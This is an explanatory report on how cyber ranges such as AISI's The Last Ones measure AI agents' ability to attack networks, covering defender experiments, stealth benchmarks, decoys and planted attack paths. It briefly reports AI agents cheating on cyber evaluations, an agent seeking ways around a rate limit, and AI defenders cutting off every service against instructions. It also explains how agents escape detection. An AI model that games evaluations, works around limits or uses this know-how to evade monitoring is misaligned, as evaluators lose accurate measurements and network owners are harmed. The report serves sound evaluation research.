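# Do simplified test networks overstate or understate what AI agents can do as intruders?

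## What a simulated network measures

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines used to practise or test attack and defence. Most ranges are for training people, but AI developers and government institutes now also use ranges to find out how far an AI agent can get as an intruder. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work towards a goal over many steps. Governments use the test results to judge how fast the threat is growing and how to advise organisations to respond.

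A range is simpler than the networks it represents. It usually has no security team watching for intruders, which makes the agent's work easier. But it also tends to lack the careless employees and old, forgotten servers that real intruders exploit. The scores could therefore be too high or too low, depending partly on what they are meant to measure.

Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, often before release, and in particular from a range called The Last Ones.

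### From single puzzles to networks

AISI has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, and at first relied on capture-the-flag challenges, a format from hacking competitions. The player connects to a vulnerable server where the designers have hidden a string of text, the flag, and wins by finding it. A program can grade the attempt by comparing two strings, which suits an institute that often has little time with a new model.

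In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's own work, Ghanem (2025) described what these puzzles leave out. Nearly all of them run on Linux servers, while corporate networks also run Windows. The typical puzzle has at most a handful of machines on a flat network where each can reach all the others, so a quick scan reveals the whole layout. Few puzzles include false trails, and even fewer include monitoring. Scoring is pass or fail, which gives little information about how far a failed attempt got. Ghanem also pointed out that much of a real intrusion is boring. Competition designers have no reason to make players spend hours mapping a network, but he expected the informative differences between humans and models to appear in that kind of work.

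He granted that a designer could fix any one of these gaps in a puzzle. AISI chose instead to build from scratch, with virtual machines running on its own physical servers, because it wanted control over operating systems, firewalls and unpatched software. Existing ranges were unsuitable because some dated from an earlier generation of AI and others were built to teach people one vulnerability at a time. Software that generates ranges automatically is poor at producing a coherent story, in which, say, a document on one machine reveals the design of another part of the network.

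Success rates fell with the move from puzzles to more realistic simulated networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level puzzles but finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular, a company that runs its own hacking evaluations, reported a similar gap. This OpenAI model solved 20 of 22 self-contained challenges at least once but averaged 59% on scenarios that require a complete attack. Part of that second gap comes from the scoring, since counting challenges solved at least once is more generous than taking an average.

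### How a run goes

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes the institute's ranges as networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities that experts have arranged into a chain of attack. The route to the goal is therefore planted, and the designers know it works. The Last Ones range has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network), and the attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the entire network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours, though this figure does not come from a timed attempt.

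The agent starts with a foothold in the network, which is the first machine or account that an intruder controls. The test covers what the agent does from there, above all lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others in the same network. Ghanem said AISI chose this starting point because intruders have many ways of getting in, and it wanted to know what a model could do afterwards. He added that AISI did not evaluate whether an agent could use the people inside a network to get further.

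On other ranges the goal may be narrower than a full takeover, such as finding a protected piece of data, an example AISI gives. In either case the agent works alone. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the conditions. The agent has a command line and can run Python programs. When the record of its work grows too long for the model to hold at once, a summary written by the model replaces the older part. The agent learns whether it has completed the whole task but gets no signal about partial progress.

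Each run has a token budget, which limits how many tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) the model may use. The run ends when the budget is used up, if it hasn't ended already. For The Last Ones, the budget is 100 million tokens, counting everything the model reads, reasons through and writes. A run of that length cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model.

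AISI then reports how many runs reached the end and how many of the 32 steps the average run completed. The step count is more informative, but it gives every step equal weight, and the progress of actual runs suggests that the steps are not equally hard. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, reached step 7 on slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the trajectory whether such a model lacks the technical skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to check how an agent passed a step before crediting it with the intended attack.

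### The results, and how AISI read them

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that it finished 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. The seven failed runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, a little past the middle of the attack. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

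A month later, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The range is now routinely used to compare models. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol first on it that summer, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. AISI has since used harder ranges too. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models solved one of them, a hardened range called Zero Energy.

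AISI's other range of that spring, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint did not complete it. AISI warned against concluding that the model was weak at industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the sections of the range that consist of ordinary IT. The later steps in a chain test only the agents that get through the earlier ones. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, so that version could handle the industrial part, but how the first version would have done there remains unknown.

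Based on the April result, AISI called the model "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems on its own, once someone has gained access to the network. Three successes are enough to support this claim, because it doesn't cover how often the model succeeds. AISI made no claim either way about other kinds of network. The ranges had no defensive software and no active defenders, meaning people or programs that watch the network during the attack and respond to it, and agents were not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore said that it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. It had also explicitly directed the model to attack and given it the network access to do so.

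All these caveats concern ways the range was easier to attack than a real network. The April post does not consider the omissions that could have made it harder.

### Three quantities behind one score

A range result, such as "3 of 10", is what an agent achieved on a range under stated conditions. Readers take it as evidence about at least three different quantities.

The narrowest measure is the range success rate. This is the share of runs that would reach the end if AISI repeatedly reset The Last Ones and ran the same model with the same foothold, tools, feedback and budget of 100 million tokens. The ten actual runs are a sample of those hypothetical runs.

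Evaluators use the term elicitation for the work and money they put into prompts, tools and budget to get the best out of a model. The most the model could do on the same range with the best elicitation can be called its elicitation ceiling, and it can be far above the range success rate. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded zero for all of them, including the model that finishes six times in ten. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint was still making more progress with more tokens when its budget ran out at 100 million, and AISI treats a score taken from a rising curve as a lower bound on capability.

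The result for the newer checkpoint is less clear. McFadyen and colleagues found that its curve flattened before the limit, at a high average short of all 32 steps. By "flattened" they mean that each tenfold increase in tokens added less than one percentage point. They caution that a plateau is specific to the protocol, and that a different scaffold (the program that connects the model to its tools) or a different way of using the same tokens could still raise it. They deliberately used simple techniques. Evaluators cannot directly observe the best performance that elicitation could produce, so they can only raise the known minimum.

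Most readers want to know the field success rate, the share of attempts that would succeed against real networks. This rate is defined only for a specified set of networks. The target class of a range result is the set of real networks it is meant to be informative about. The same agent has very different field success rates if the target class is "small firms with no security staff" rather than "banks".

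Two details of the definition matter in practice. One is the starting point. If the attempt begins outside the network, then

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{foothold}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{foothold}),$$

and a range that hands over the foothold bears only on the second factor. Take an invented case: an agent that got in one time in five, and then reached its goal 30% of the time, would have a field success rate of 6%. For an intruder who buys stolen access the first factor is close to one, and the range is nearer to the real situation.

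The rate is also per attempt. An intruder who can make ten independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^{10}$, where $p$ is the rate for a single attempt. That probability is 97% at $p = 30\%$ and about 52% at $p = 7\%$. Assuming independence favors the intruder outside a laboratory, because a failed attempt may alert a real target, whereas a range is reset after every run.

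A range result overstates a quantity if it is higher than that quantity's true value and understates it if it is lower. The same 30% can overstate one quantity and understate another. It may understate the elicitation ceiling, because the token budget was too small, and overstate the field success rate against companies with a good security team. For the field success rate against neglected networks, it could be too high or too low.

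AISI measured the range success rate without a defender, so the missing defender leads to error only when someone applies that rate to networks that have defenders. A tight token budget can hide part of what the model could do even on the range, and it can also mislead about real networks if intruders are willing to spend more than the evaluator did.

### How little ten runs settle

Even the range success rate is poorly known. Three successes in ten suggest 30%, but the exact 95% interval for the true rate (statisticians call it the Clopper–Pearson interval) runs from about 7% to about 65%. The ends have a simple meaning. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes in ten would still turn up about once in 40 series of ten runs. If it were 65%, three or fewer would turn up about equally often. The same calculation for the other results on The Last Ones gives these intervals:

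| Model | Full solves | True rates compatible with the result (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The intervals overlap heavily. The rise from 3 to 6 full solves between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints is weak evidence of improvement. If both had the same true solve rate, a gap at least that large would appear more than a third of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37). Cooling Tower, which the newer checkpoint was the first to complete, is stronger evidence. A model that fails all ten attempts might still have a one-in-four chance of solving the range on each attempt. Step counts help because every run contributes a number between 0 and 32 instead of a yes or a no. The averages of 16 and 22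 steps are more informative for comparing Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview than their totals of zero and three full solves.

AISI's March 2026 paper on puzzles, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, acknowledges that its samples were too small to estimate true success rates precisely, though large enough to show that bigger budgets raise them.

More runs would make only the success rate on this range more precise. Estimating a rate near 30% to within ten percentage points either way takes about 80 runs. A full run with Opus 4.6 cost $85, so 80 would cost close to $7,000 for one model on one range. That is not excessive, though a short testing window before a release may be harder to extend than the budget. All 80 runs would be attempts on the same 20 or so machines, with the same planted path, so The Last Ones would still be a sample of one network from any class of targets.

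## Networks without defenders

No one was monitoring The Last Ones when the agents attacked it, and in July 2026 AISI reported that its ranges still had no active defenders. Even Zero Energy, the hardened range, has no security team. The lack of defenders seems to be the most obvious reason to think that range results overstate what an agent could do to a real company, but how much they overstate it depends on what defenders would have done.

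### From trace to response

On a monitored network, an intruder's action leaves a trace, such as a line in a login record or an unusual connection between two machines. Detection software compares traces with rules or with normal activity, and raises an alert for some of them. A person or program then has to act on the alert, for instance by blocking an account or disconnecting a machine, before the intruder reaches the goal. If any of these steps fails, the intruder can carry on.

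Activity that leaves traces on a network does not always trigger an alert. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an exercise in which the institute let AI models attack a test copy of its own research platform. The copy held no real data, but it had the same detection systems as the live platform. Starting with an ordinary researcher's access, the strongest models could chain several flaws together to reach data they had no permission to read. A model found one five-step chain for less than £150 in tokens. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity. A more advanced system, with sensors on the machines, flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials. AISI did not report whether anyone would have stopped the agents in time.

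### How a small risk compounds

Suppose that every step of The Last Ones carried a 5% chance that a defender would detect the agent and expel it for good, and that the steps were independent of each other. An attack that would otherwise succeed has to survive all 32 steps:

$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19.$$

Only 19% of those attacks would get through. A model that solves the undefended range 60% of the time, as the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview did, would solve the defended one about 12% of the time.

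The 5% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. With a risk of 1% per step, the model would still succeed about 43% of the time, and with 10%, only about 2%. The risk per step is itself a product of the links described above. If half of all steps raised an alert and the defenders responded in time to one alert in ten, the risk would be 5%. If they responded in time to two in ten, the risk would double to 10%, and the model's chance of success would fall from 12% to about 2%.

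Assuming that the risk of detection at each step is independent describes real networks poorly, because the agent faces the same defences throughout. If the detection software has no rule for a certain tool, it will probably miss that tool at step 20 as well as at step 3. Networks also differ in how well they are defended. Suppose half of the networks in a target class have no monitoring, and the other half have a 10% chance per step of detecting and expelling the agent. The average risk is still 5% per step, but 52% of the attacks now survive, and the model's 60% success rate falls to 31%. Nearly all of its successes come from the unmonitored half.

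Other departures from independence make things worse for the intruder. Scanning a whole network is much noisier than reading a file. If four of the 32 steps carried a 40% risk each and the others none, the average would again be 5%, but only 13% of attacks would survive. An analyst who has seen one suspicious login will also look harder at the next.

The risk also depends on the agent. A step in AISI's count can take many commands, including failed attempts that leave traces, so a clumsy model exposes itself more than a skilled one for the same progress. The formula covers only defenders who react during the attack. Defenders can also change the network before the attack starts, which mattered more in the experiments.

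### The same networks with and without defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) compared AI attacks on the same networks with and without AI defenders. Several of them work at Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company. The attacker in all of these comparisons was Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished The Last Ones. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that Alias Robotics develops for customers to run on their own computers.

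The experiments used two networks from MHBench, an open-source range platform, one with 6 machines and one with 30. Every machine held a flag, and each session lasted 60 minutes. The defence was either a single defender on one machine, a separate defender on every machine, or one central defender with administrator access to all of them.

| Defence | Flags taken, 6 machines | Flags taken, 30 machines |
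|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One machine defended | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One central defender | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

In their introduction, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that the attacker fell from 100% to 0% on both networks. Their table shows that this is true only of the smaller one. On the larger network, the undefended attacker never reached the database section, which held ten of the 30 flags. The paper's defensive success rates count those ten flags as defended. One defended web server therefore scores 40%, although the attacker took 18 flags, compared with 20 without a defender.

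Defending a single machine made little difference because the attacker went around it. On the small network, a second web server had the same flaw as the defended one. The large network had ten interchangeable web servers, and in one variant the defender protected a database that the attacker never reached.

The zeros came mostly from defenders hardening the machines early. On the small network, they finished within 3 to 15 minutes, while the attacker had needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag when there were no defenders. The defenders didn't have to catch anyone, so these results don't test whether they can notice an intruder's traces and respond in time. The defenders were also cheap to run. The central Opus 4.6 defender cost $1.31 for a session on the 30-machine network.

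A more demanding comparison used two professional ranges from CYBER RANGES, which supplies exercises to governments and armed forces. One models a technology company's network of about 20 machines. The other is a military exercise with about 15 machines, split between a healthcare provider and a government agency. Here the defender could see the monitoring system and started 30 minutes before the attacker.

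| Range | Defender | Machines taken | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | None | 11 of 13 found | 4 h 11 min |
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min |
| Military | None | 16, including one outside the planned 15 | about 48 h over several sessions |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 6 h 53 min |
| Military | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 | 4 h 39 min |

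On the enterprise range, the attacker won every time. The Opus 4.6 defender changed all passwords in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions on a Windows network. But it left the default passwords on the monitoring system, where the attacker found a record of the defender's commands, including a new password. The fall from 11 machines to 6 is weak evidence that the defender helped, because an earlier undefended session also ended at 6 after some workstations crashed. The threefold increase in time is stronger evidence, but it also comes from a single defended run.

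On the military range, an attacker took 16 machines when the network had no defenders, and attackers took none when it did. But the attacker on the undefended network had about 48 hours, while those facing defenders had less than seven. Its first session lasted about four hours, and the three machines it took in that time, all firewalls, are a fairer baseline than the full 16.

The alias2-mini defender's zero came from the strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts already on the range, which were enough to keep the attacker out for the length of the session. The defender put firewall rules on its own machine instead of the ones under attack, watched the wrong part of the network, and never detected the attacker. The Opus 4.6 defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes, blocked it 16 minutes later, and kept it out for the remaining six hours. Its run is the only one of the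 four in which detection and response clearly decided the outcome.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that a defender driven by a language model behaves differently each time, and that single runs are therefore not enough.

### Defenders that no business could employ

On the 30-machine network, the winning defenders blocked incoming traffic so thoroughly that every server became unreachable, even though they had been instructed to keep the services running. A company whose customers can't reach its website has lost much of what it was trying to protect. But the test counted only flags, so disconnecting the network would have earned the same score as a successful defence that kept the services running.

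The result of 0 of 30 is therefore very weak evidence of how Opus 4.6 would fare against a defender who has to keep the business open. As an estimate of the field success rate against ordinary companies, it would probably be too low. Unrealistic defenders can make a test understate an attacker's ability, just as leaving defenders out can overstate it. A fairer test would count a defence as successful only if the attacker failed and the services stayed up.

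The defenders had other advantages, including administrator credentials and, on the professional ranges, full documentation of the network. The rules on those ranges also barred the attacker from targeting the defender's own machine. The descriptions of the ranges mention no simulated staff, so the defender probably didn't have to pick out the attack from thousands of alerts caused by ordinary work. The MHBench defenders were told that an attack was about to start.

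The head start is harder to judge. Many real organisations still use factory passwords after having had years to secure their networks, so the head start may not be too short. Unlike those organisations, the AI defender prepares for an attack, goes through all the machines in half an hour and needs nobody's permission to change them. The attacker therefore faces a recently hardened network, which is a different class of target from a neglected one.

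Designers can give defenders a more limited role. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested automated defenders on a range with simulated users, and varied the user traffic, the attacker's strategy and the layout of the network. For comparison, five people with experience in analysing logs did the same job using only an alert dashboard and a web form for sending predefined actions to the machines. A defender restricted in this way can't shut down everything unless the designers include that action.

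In the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argued that evaluations now need active defenders because models have outgrown tests on passive, vulnerable systems. They acknowledged that tests with defenders are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. They also noted that tests of attack alone leave out any help AI gives defenders.

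Another advantage of AI defenders, for Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, is that they improve along with the attackers, so the range stays difficult. That is useful for a test that models can't saturate, but it is a drawback for a government that wants to know how fast the threat is growing. The attacker's score could stay flat for years while both sides got much better and organisations without an AI defender faced growing danger. To measure growth, an evaluator would have to keep the defender fixed and change only the attacker.

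### Twenty defended attacks

In June 2026, an overlapping group of researchers returned to the two professional ranges to test whether an AI agent could imitate the habits of known hacking groups (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026, *Synthetic APTs*). They instructed Opus 4.6 to act as each of five groups with links to Russia, China or North Korea, and ran each version on both ranges against both defender models. All 20 attacks lasted about five and a half hours and included a defender and the 30-minute head start.

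Balassone and colleagues classify all ten attacks on the enterprise network as compromises, and all ten on the military network as defended or as stalemates. An attack counted as a compromise if it gained control of the domain (the group of machines and accounts that Active Directory manages) or took at least three machines through lateral movement. One of the enterprise attacks did not meet this definition. It took only two firewalls and got no further, because the defender had already changed the passwords in Active Directory. On the military network, one attacker took two machines after the defender's session had ended, and the run still counted as a defence.

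Balassone and colleagues attribute the split to the layout of the networks. The military range strictly separates its sections, while the enterprise range lets an intruder move around easily after getting in. This explanation is plausible, but two ranges are not enough to establish it, and they also differ in their passwords. The enterprise range had preset passwords on its firewalls and monitoring tools, while the military range had strong ones, and the April runs had shown how much those mattered.

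The ten military runs also show little about the defenders. Opus 4.6 had needed about 48 hours to take over that range when nobody was defending it, so an attack of five and a half hours would probably have failed to do so even without defenders. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would have made no difference, because the attackers had run out of things to try and were repeating their scans. But Opus 4.6 had also had sessions with little progress on the undefended range before it succeeded.

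The enterprise runs are more informative about defenders. The attackers took an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 defended the network and 9.8 when alias2-mini did, and all five imitated groups did better against alias2-mini. The 9.8 average is not far below the 11 machines Opus 4.6 took when it attacked with no defender present. A poor defender seems to help very little, and a good one limited the damage without preventing it.

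Early detection did not help much either. The fastest detection took eight minutes, and that attacker still went on to take all 12 machines, including the defender's. In another run, the defender never noticed an attacker that gained control of the whole domain in 84 minutes. The most useful thing a defender did was change preset passwords before the attack began. The chance of an alert is therefore a bad substitute for the 5% in the compounding calculation, because that figure requires the defender to expel the intruder as well as detect it.

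Balassone and colleagues describe the head start as a best case for the defence. They did not test a defender that starts work after the intruder is already inside.

The most consistent finding was that the attacker turned the defender's own software against it. In eight of the ten enterprise runs, the attacker took over the software that the defender used to manage and inspect the machines, and sent its own commands through it, because nobody had changed the preset password. A range without security software therefore lacks a barrier to intruders, but it also lacks a tool they could use on a badly run network.

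### Whether agents could be quiet

All of this evidence comes from agents that made a lot of noise. AISI's tests did not penalize noise, so they can't show how an agent would behave if its user wanted it to stay hidden. If agents could be quiet on request, the risk of detection at each step would be lower than their current behaviour suggests.

The most direct measurement is *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, July 2026), which gave eight models 14 small hacking tasks, each with both a discreet and a careless solution. Three AI models read the complete record of each run and voted on whether the agent had given itself away or broken other rules of careful work. Agents solved the task in 68% of 771 runs. They did so cleanly in 44% of the runs and carelessly in almost 25%, so about one solution in three was careless. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, solved the task cleanly in 53.8% of its runs.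 On one task, agents reached the goal 70% of the time but never cleanly.

Dawson and Wood also examined eight careless runs, which they chose because the agents had explained their reasoning. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol hit a limit on the number of requests and started looking for ways around it. A careful human intruder might have taken the limit as a warning and stopped.

The prompt neither asked for stealth nor discouraged it, so these figures show how agents behave by default. They don't show how often an agent would be caught, because the tasks had no security team and some of the rules, such as not destroying data, are as much about professional conduct as about hiding. Three of the eight tested models also served as the judges, and human experts have yet to check the verdicts. The test set-up may also have discouraged patience, because it stopped any command after 30 seconds, while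 some request limits required a 60-second wait.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told the attacker to be stealthy by scanning slowly, pausing after failures and moving to no more than two new machines a day. It still compromised 11 machines in about four hours on the undefended enterprise range, and made more than 6,000 attempts to guess passwords in the defended run. They concluded that their results probably overestimate how well defenders would detect a real intruder. However, the operator also told the agent to compromise the machines and complete the range, which competed with the instruction to be stealthy.

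Agents imitating real hacking groups were no better at hiding. Some of those groups are known for stealth, but Balassone and colleagues saw none of the usual methods, such as disguising traffic or removing traces, in any of the 20 runs. Agents that took over the defender's management software became harder to spot because their commands looked like ordinary administration, but they may have chosen that route only because it worked. In the AgentCyberRange benchmark, agents also set off honeypots, which are decoys meant to raise an alarm. Irregular scores evasion as a separate skill.

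So far, telling an agent to be quiet has not been enough, but the evidence comes almost entirely from Opus 4.6, an older model, and from one company's software. Dawson and Wood suggest that models are noisy because their training rewards them for reaching the goal and rarely penalizes the traces they leave, though they did not test this hypothesis. If they are right, a developer or a determined attacker could train the noise away, and today's detection rates would be a poor guide to later models. Reducing the risk per step from 5% to 1% would raise the model in the earlier calculation from 12% back to 43%.

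## Small networks and planted paths

The Last Ones has about 20 machines, while a large company has thousands. Cost is one reason. Simulated networks with many machines are relatively expensive to build and maintain, according to *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of AI systems for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses). Designers also want to know that an attack is possible, so they usually plant a path to the goal. An agent on such a range has little to search and can count on a path existing. But it may have only one way through, whereas a large, old network can offer many that nobody intended.

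### The odds that a weakness exists

Suppose that 1% of the machines in real networks have a weakness an intruder could use, and that each machine's chance is independent of the others'. A network of $n$ machines then contains at least one weak machine with probability

$$1 - 0.99^n.$$

In this example, the chance that a network has at least one weak machine is 18% for 20 machines and practically 100% for 1,000. If a designer copied 20 machines at random from such networks, the range would be impossible to attack about four times in five. Planting a path raises the chance that the range can be attacked from 18% to 100%. A model that finishes the range 30% of the time would therefore succeed against only about 5.5% of real 20-machine networks, even if it were just as good at finding the weakness there. For networks of 1,000 machines, planting a path makes almost no difference, because nearly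 all of them already have a weak machine.

The intruder still has to find that machine, which takes longer in a large network. Suppose the intruder examines one machine at a time, with a 1% chance each time that a defender detects and expels it.

| Machines in the network | At least one is weak | Intruder finds a weak one before being expelled |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 16% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
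| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

The defender hardly changes the intruder's chance of success on the small network, because the search ends before detection becomes likely, but halves it on the large one. Beyond a few hundred machines, size stops mattering, and the result depends on whether the intruder tends to find a weak machine before being detected. If $w$ is the chance that a machine is weak and $d$ the chance of detection per machine, the intruder wins with a probability close to $w/(w+d)$. An intruder who can pick out machines that are three times as likely to be weak would raise its chances from 50% to 75%. Skill at choosing targets therefore matters a lot on a large, monitored network, but a range with 20 machines and no defender barely tests it.

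Both 1% figures are invented, and the model is crude. An intruder who finds one weak machine still needs a route from it to the goal. Also, a company that forgot to update one server has probably forgotten others, so some networks have many weak machines and others have none.

### Knowing that a route exists

A planted path also helps an agent decide where to look, because each machine it rules out makes the remaining ones more likely to be weak. If the agent knows that exactly one of 20 machines is weak, each starts with a 5% chance of being that machine. Once the agent has ruled out 15, each of the remaining five has a 20% chance. In a real network where each machine independently has a 1% chance of being weak, ruling out 15 leaves the others at 1%.

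The guarantee that a route exists also gives the agent more reason to persist. If half of all networks have a route, and a day's search finds an existing route 60% of the time, a fruitless day lowers the chance that there is one from 50% to 29%. A real intruder with other targets might sensibly move on. On a range the chance stays at 100%, so an agent that finds nothing should conclude that it has missed something. Evaluators don't have to tell the agent that a route exists, because an instruction to take over a network that looks like a test already implies that someone has made it possible.

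In *PACEbench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) called this assumption a "presumption of guilt". They collected 17 real vulnerabilities and first gave agents one vulnerable machine at a time, then networks of several machines without disclosing how many were vulnerable. Some networks included fully patched machines running ordinary applications. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.412 on the single machines and 0.263 on the networks, although agents had 150 steps on a network and only 80 on a single machine. All six models that solved anything scored lower on the networks.

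The direction is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The two scores fit 7 successes out of 17 and 5 out of 19, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. The agreement between models adds less than it seems to, because they all faced the same tasks. To illustrate the effect of patched machines, PACEbench gives the example of a flaw that several models exploited when it was the only target but none exploited in a network. By the paper's own definition, though, that type of network has no patched machines. The example shows that agents did worse with several targets, but it can't show that harmless machines distracted them.

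A direct test would run the same agent on pairs of networks that differ only in whether the planted path is intact, without telling it which is which. AISI's Zero Energy range has no planted path, so it puts an agent closer to a real intruder's position.

Agents may also benefit from knowing which weaknesses designers tend to plant. A designer who needs a weakness that works every time is likely to choose a well-documented one, and a model trained on published solutions to hacking puzzles has probably seen it. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, suggests that such solutions in the training data may explain some of AI models' success on puzzles. It adds that developers might eventually train models on its test networks too, and proposes withholding some networks. None of these studies measured how much familiarity helps on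 a range.

### Mostly decoys

A designer can make the search harder by adding decoy hosts, which lead nowhere and waste the agent's time. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that a team at Fudan University published in June 2026, has eight ranges with 156 internal machines in total. Of these, 43 lie on a planted path and the other 113 are decoys. Each range has 15 to 23 machines, and its path runs through three to six of them. Some ranges also have antivirus software, machines that restart from time to time, or a simulated defender that reacts to noisy behaviour.

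The agent received only the address of an entry point and had to take over as much of the range as it could in 500 steps and two hours. Liu, Dai and colleagues ran six combinations of model and software three times each. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, did best, solving an average of 31.7% of the tasks. It solved 43.9% in at least one of its three runs. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 15.0%, not counting 12 runs that ended because the model refused to continue.

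The benchmark's 31.7% is close to GPT-5.5's 30% on The Last Ones only by coincidence. The benchmark checks each machine for a marker that proves the agent took it over, so its percentage measures partial progress. An agent could score 31.7% without reaching the end of any path. The published rates are multiples of 1/41, so a task can't be one of the eight complete ranges.

In the failed runs that Liu, Dai and colleagues examined, agents spent many steps on machines with no weakness they could exploit. An experienced tester would rank the machines by the services they expose, the credentials already in hand, and what each machine might lead to. The agents were often poor at this, and they also kept setting off honeypots.

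The decoys probably explain only part of the low scores. Even with concrete hints about the weaknesses, GPT-5.5 solved only 46.3% of the tasks, so most of its failures had other causes. In one range, the planted path led from a company wiki to a code repository and then to another application, where the agent had to discover a new flaw. Agents took over the wiki but didn't search it thoroughly for the passwords the next step required, and none of the six systems completed the path. PentestGPT-V2, an agent built for penetration testing, failed there too. Liu, Dai and colleagues did not run the ranges without decoys, so the decoys' own effect on the scores remains unknown.

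Even these ranges are easier than a network where 1% of machines are weak. The first range has 21 machines, five of them on the path. An intruder that examined them in random order would go through fewer than three decoys, on average, before reaching a machine on the path. In a network of 1,000 machines with ten weak ones, it would go through an average of 90 decoys before reaching a weak machine. The comparison ignores the barriers between sections of a network, which keep an intruder from reaching every machine at the start. It still suggests that an agent that spends ten steps on each decoy would use up a 500-step budget long before finding a weak machine in the larger network.

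### One way through

So far, the small size of these networks has mostly helped the agent, but it becomes a handicap when a network has only one route and the agent misses a link in it.

Singer and colleagues give the clearest description of how designers plant routes. Their platform, MHBench, on which the Opus 4.6 attacker faced AI defenders, has 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines. They built ten by hand and 30 with a program. The program creates two to four sections of 7 to 15 machines each, connects the sections at random, and marks 30% of the internal machines as goals. It then lays a path from the attacker to every goal and gives each link on the path a weakness, such as outdated software or a password saved in plain text. Finally, a checker confirms that the attacker can reach every goal. Most of the networks that the researchers fully solved had only one successful attack path.

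The study used these networks to compare two ways of running the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. A simple agent that typed its own commands reached at least one goal in 3 of the 40 networks. With Incalmo, the model chose among five broad tasks, such as scanning the network or moving to another machine, and conventional programs carried them out. Incalmo also kept a map of what the model had found and suggested possible paths. With this help, the model reached at least one goal in 37 networks, and each successful attack cost at most $15. Both counts are lenient because a network counted if the model reached one goal in any of five attempts. With Incalmo, the model reached every goal in only nine networks.

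The gap of 34 networks is strong evidence that the surrounding software matters a lot, but it may overstate Incalmo's ability. The same researchers supplied the weaknesses in the networks and the library of attacks that Incalmo uses, so its tools probably suited the planted paths better than they would suit an unfamiliar company's network. Incalmo also looks for paths by trying every combination, which its designers found workable for networks of a few hundred machines.

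Incalmo failed completely on three networks for the same reason. The attacker had to scan once from outside and again from a machine it had taken over, because each position revealed different targets. The planning model didn't seem to account for this. In a network with other routes, the same mistake might only have delayed the attack.

The Opus 4.6 attacker ran into a similar problem on the 30-machine MHBench network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that it never reached the databases because it overlooked the one service the designers had used to connect them to the rest of the network. A real company might have had an old backup connection to the databases, or an administrator who used the same password everywhere. If so, the test network understates what the agent could have done at such a company.

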